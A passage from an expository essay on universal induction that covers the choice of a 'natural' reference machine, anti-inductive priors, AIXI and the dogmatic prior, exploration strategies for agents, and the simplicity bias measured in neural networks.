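These comparisons overlook that there are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors, and that they disagree. Each chess position has one correct value, so two programs that approximate it have the same target. Sterkenburg adds that *any* computable method counts as an approximation of some Solomonoff predictor, on a machine where the approximation reaches only that method. This includes the inverted rule, so advice to approximate the gold standard doesn't exclude even anti-induction until someone specifies the machine.

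### The search for a natural machine

Hutter described identifying "natural" universal machines as the most important, and probably the hardest, open problem in universal induction. Most people would call the machine with the thousand 1s unnatural, but it is much harder to explain why without already assuming that order is more likely than disorder.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest counting a machine as natural if some agreed standard machine can imitate it with a short program. They reason that if a machine were biased towards a complicated string, the program imitating it would be long because it would have to contain the string. For the same reason, they like assembly language, the low-level code into which computers translate other languages. A programmer can invent a language with a one-letter name for a thousand-digit number, but a program that uses the name will include all thousand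 digits once it is translated into assembly code.

Their test doesn't exclude the anti-inductive machine. An ordinary computer needs only a short program to imitate it, because the urn is easy to simulate and "a thousand 1s" is easy to describe. This machine makes simple things look complex, and the test only detects the opposite fault. To exclude it, we need the reverse requirement, that the machine can imitate the standard one with a short program. It fails this requirement because the program takes a thousand bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers demanding both, but objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. If we had adopted the anti-inductive machine as the standard, ordinary computers would fail instead.

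The ordinary machine needs only a short program to imitate the anti-inductive one, which needs a long program to imitate the ordinary one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to use such differences to rank machines without choosing a standard. He considered a random walk from machine to machine, in which the probability of each step depends on the length of the program that one machine needs to imitate the next. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often would have a claim to be the natural ones. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* reports that no stable pattern exists.

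Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that it would be circular to choose the most natural machine as the standard for naturalness. They suggest that people may agree more easily on a natural way of encoding programs than on a natural machine, though the two choices are equivalent. Failing that, they hold that any intuitively natural machine will do, since each such machine can simulate the others with a short program. That is plausible for the machines that human engineers have built. But the intuitions belong to people who already reason inductively, so the argument gives an anti-inductive reasoner no reason to share them.

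### A language for human beings

Philosophers have approached the same choice by asking what the language should be like. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, begins with the attractive answer that the language's basic words should match the real divisions in nature ("cut nature at the joints"). In such a language "green" would be short and "grue" long, and the shortness of a description would be a good guide to its truth.

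We don't know that language, but Pruss thinks there is a more basic problem. A main purpose of inductive reasoning is to discover which concepts match nature's divisions. If the right prior already reflected those divisions, people would have to know much of what science discovers before doing any science.

Using the current language of science works better, but only some of the time. Pruss borrows the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between ordinary science, which works within an established set of concepts, and revolutionary science, which replaces them. During a revolution, the new theory is either impossible to state in the old language or absurdly long. A prior based on the old language would therefore penalise the new theory unfairly, since much of the point of the revolution is to introduce a language in which the world looks simpler.

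Some restriction is still necessary. Pruss imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions, so that anyone who used it would begin almost certain that fairies explain everything. Pruss proposes choosing a language that suits human nature, and in particular the way people communicate. Pruss accepts that this is anthropocentric and thinks that human epistemology should be.

Pruss offers two answers to the question of why a language that suits us would lead to the truth. The first is that human nature may require people to place some trust in it. The second is that a good God who loves the truth would have made that trust well founded. The second would answer the question, but only for people who believe in such a God. The first resembles the Fair-Treatment Principle, which lets people keep their existing ways of reasoning until they find a specific fault. It shares that principle's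 weakness, because creatures whose nature suited the anti-inductive machine could trust their own nature on the same grounds.

The proposal does describe what people do. Nobody begins by picking a universal machine from a list, and a child has to start learning with human concepts. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. Pruss's argument fits that description, since it recommends the biases humans already have on the grounds that we are human.

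## Priors in acting agents and trained networks

A predictor with a bad universal prior can recover from it, because it sees the next digit whatever it forecast. An agent also chooses actions, and it sees only the results of the ones it takes. If its prior makes an action look bad enough, the agent may never take it, and so never get the evidence that would change its mind.

### The action nobody tries

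Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B at every step. A always yields a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns probability e to the hypothesis that B always yields 1, and probability 1 − e to the hypothesis that trying B once ends all reward forever. With n steps left, staying with A yields n/2. Switching to B yields n under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second, so its expected total reward is en. The agent therefore tries B only if e is above 1/2, however many steps are left. Waiting doesn't help, because A yields 0.5 under both hypotheses and so never changes e.

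If e is 0.4 and B is good, the agent earns 500 over a thousand steps when it could have earned 1,000. At the end it still gives B a 40% chance of being good.

The agent gets stuck because it expects the loss to be permanent. If the bad hypothesis were only that B gives no reward, the agent would lose at most 0.5 by trying B once and could then go back to A. Trying B would be worthwhile whenever e was above 1/(n + 1), which is less than one in a thousand if there are a thousand steps left.

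Ordinary anti-induction is easier to correct. Suppose that action A always gives a reward and action B never does, and that an agent applies the inverted rule to each action separately, always taking the one it thinks more likely to give a reward next. It starts with A, gets a reward, and so expects A to fail next time. It then switches to B and stays with it, because each failure makes it more confident that B will succeed next time. But the agent observes these failures, which are evidence against the inverted rule. If it had started with odds of 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ for Laplace's rule against the inverted one, it would return to A after 71 failures.

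### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with decision theory to define an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, meaning every way a program could produce observations and rewards in response to actions. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Like the Solomonoff predictor, it is uncomputable.

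*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though other agents do better in particular environments. This is another case of immodesty, and the agent that never tries B is optimal in the same sense.

A predictor also has the regret bound, which holds on every sequence and limits the damage from choosing the wrong reference machine. AIXI has no such protection, because the bound compares two forecasters on the same sequence, and agents that act differently observe different sequences. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but in general it doesn't learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

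### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter show how badly this can turn out. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do after any history. They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always take A", and any universal mixture. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small positive ε. It is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

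As long as the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the original mixture give its observations the same probability, so their relative weights never change. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the original mixture has a weight of ε/(1 + ε). A departure from the policy can be worth at most this much, on a scale where 1 means full reward for ever. Following the policy is worth its expected reward under the original mixture.

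The theorem is that the policy's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed the policy so far and the expected value of continuing, under the original mixture, is more than ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI keeps to the policy until its expected future reward falls to 1% of the maximum. It might deviate only then, because it has little reward left to lose. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*, because it can make AIXI conform to any ideology that a program can express. A later version of the theorem, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, pairs every environment with its own copy that punishes deviation from the policy.

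Suppose, for example, that AIXI earns 1 for naming the colour of the next ball correctly and 0 for getting it wrong, and that every ball is red. A policy of naming white on two draws out of every three, and red on the third, earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 AIXI would earn by choosing between the two colours with a coin toss. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, and a small enough ε, AIXI follows it forever. Its forecasts of the colours are still inductive, and after seeing enough red balls it becomes practically certain that the next one is red. It keeps naming white on two draws out of three because it expects endless punishment if it departs from the policy.

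This takes very little bias. Leike and Hutter calculate that if ε is 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs at most seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. Seven bits hardly matter to a predictor, which can recover even from a thousand-bit handicap. Unlike the machine that favoured the inverted rule, the dogmatic machine can imitate the standard machine with a short program. If the policy is simple, the standard machine can also imitate the dogmatic one with a fairly short program, so requiring short programs in both directions doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine.

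### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as AIXI. If the priors differ, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum under some universal prior.

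AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, so it isn't an objective reason to prefer AIXI. Suppose a rival beats some policy in one environment. The two policies must then act differently after some shared history. A program can produce that history, then reward the original policy's next action forever and punish any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it isn't a Pareto improvement.

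Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. Later work on such agents accepts that this dependence is a problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever converging on the best actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a vast range of environments.

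### Forcing the agent to explore

The usual fix is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current probabilities, and the agent acts for a while as if it were true. In the two-action example with e at 0.01, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting "B is good", so the agent is certain to try B eventually. If B is good, the agent finds out and earns 1 per step from then on. But under its prior, trying B has a 99% chance of ending all reward.

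Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever it might learn enough from doing so. In every computable environment and with any reference machine, its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero. Leike and Hutter point out that it does this by taking actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also doubt that the guarantee is worth having, because it measures the shortfall from the best the agent can do from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap where no action earns reward therefore counts as optimal even though it earns nothing.

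The same problem affects a newer result in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random with a small fixed probability. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter had earlier proved that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for margins below 1/4. Kim and Lee's proof assumes that the agent's mixture gives positive weight to the true probabilities of its own future rewards.

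If AIQI acts at random on 1% of steps and there are two actions, it has about a 99% chance of trying B at least once in a thousand steps. Trying B helps the agent if B is good and does it permanent harm if B is a trap, and the theorem holds in both cases. Exploration is clearly right where no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that in one large class of such environments, where the agent can always get back to any situation, an agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally without a separate exploration rule. Where mistakes can be permanent, whether to explore depends on how common traps are, and an agent that hasn't yet fallen into one has to judge that from its prior.

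An agent's own actions can also interfere with its learning. AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it is predicting. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that uses a single Solomonoff prior over the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. In one environment they consider, the reward copies the last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the prior's predictions never converge to this rule, though it would be obvious to a person. Those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. Normalizing the prior so that its probabilities sum to one removes the failure for all deterministic environments.

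### The built-in bias of neural networks

Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers can measure something like a prior in the learning systems people use. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another, until the outputs match a set of examples. A large network can match its examples with an enormous number of different parameter settings. Nearly all of these give useless answers on new inputs, but training tends to find one that gives useful answers.

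Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, looked for the reason in a problem small enough to analyse. Their networks take seven binary digits and output 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They took each function's frequency as its prior probability. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method that gives low values to strings with repeated patterns.

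The probability that the untrained network produced a particular function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. A learner that picked functions uniformly at random would almost always get a complicated one.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported the same bias in a smaller network with the same seven inputs. But the researchers could not change the strength of the bias much, so the networks might have succeeded because of some other property. Mingard and colleagues used a type of unit that let them weaken the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They trained one network with the normal bias and one with the weakened bias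 on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until neither made mistakes on them, then tested both on the other 64.

About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test. The network with the normal bias did well when the target function was simple, and the one with the weakened bias did significantly worse. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Weakening the bias in the same way also hurt performance on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. The gap narrowed when the researchers made the digits harder to learn by mislabeling a quarter or half of the training images.

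The weakened network was still far from anti-Occamian. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its prior made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there were so many complicated functions that the network mostly produced those. Its prior resembles that of the reasoner who prefers the shorter of any two hypotheses but still expects the truth to be long. The experiment shows that a moderate preference for simplicity can be too weak for simple targets, and an anti-Occamian prior would presumably do even worse on them.

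Some researchers recommend leaning away from simplicity in special cases. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a very simple solution seems to solve a problem that has defeated engineers for decades, it probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature of the training data that won't be present in other data. The proposal uses a small network to detect such shortcuts. It relies on background knowledge about how hard the problem is, much as the forecasts of someone who knows what is in the ten-ball urn rely on that knowledge, so it doesn't reject Occam's razor in general.

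### Does Solomonoff's theory explain the result?

Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring links with Solomonoff induction, since its prior also falls exponentially with complexity. Sterkenburg finds their measurements interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that reading them this way is "very useful, or even meaningful". Any set of probabilities corresponds to some method of compression that gives probable things short codes. Every learner therefore favours simplicity in some sense, and Lempel–Ziv is one compressor among many. Sterkenburg would rather ask which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

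Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) are more hopeful in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They cite a proof that wide networks with random parameters are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs, but the paper leaves open whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

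The experiments are still informative despite Sterkenburg's criticism. Lempel–Ziv complexity has a fixed definition, other measures gave similar results, and the weakened network could have done as well as the normal one but did worse. The experiments support a claim about particular networks and data, and that claim doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory.

### Why the success doesn't answer Hume

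Mingard and colleagues chose the target functions themselves, so their main experiment shows that a bias towards simplicity helps when the target is simple. Their three learners do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Handwriting and photographs are also simple in the relevant way, but that is a further discovery about the world. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across many sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature. An anti-inductive reasoner can accept all these results and still expect the next problem to be different.

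Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real data and neural networks share a bias towards low complexity, and that this explains how learning can succeed despite the no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the theorem also applies to any argument from past success. They treat each learning problem as a single observation, whose value is the function that turned out to be correct. However many problems someone has seen, each function that could be correct next time is correct in an equal share of the possible continuations. A run of simple functions therefore gives someone reason to expect another only if they already expect the pattern to continue.

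Their argument also applies to natural selection, which Yudkowsky used to explain why human brains are roughly right about the world. In a simple example, each creature has a fixed answer, from 0 to 18, to each of nineteen questions. Each day brings a new question, and only the creatures with the right answer survive. If the population starts with every possible set of answers in equal numbers, one creature in nineteen survives the first day. Those that survive three days have answered three questions correctly, but still only one in nineteen of them survives the fourth. Selection works like Bayes' rule here, with the initial population as the prior. It can strengthen a useful bias already in the population, but it can't create one. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started with such a bias, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

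Their own proposal is to favour what is *accessible* over what is simple in some absolute sense. They consider a Solomonoff predictor whose programs can look up all the information someone already has, including stored data and software. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains information about the coming data that isn't in that store. A program that contained next year's sports results would easily outperform the Solomonoff predictor, but nobody can write it this year. They promise only that no realistic alternative will be much better, not that the predictor will be accurate.

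This is a regret bound like Schurz's, but it covers a far larger pool of methods. It addresses the worry that some cleverer method is within reach. It helps less against "red until tomorrow, then white", which is as accessible as "red for ever" to anyone who knows the date.
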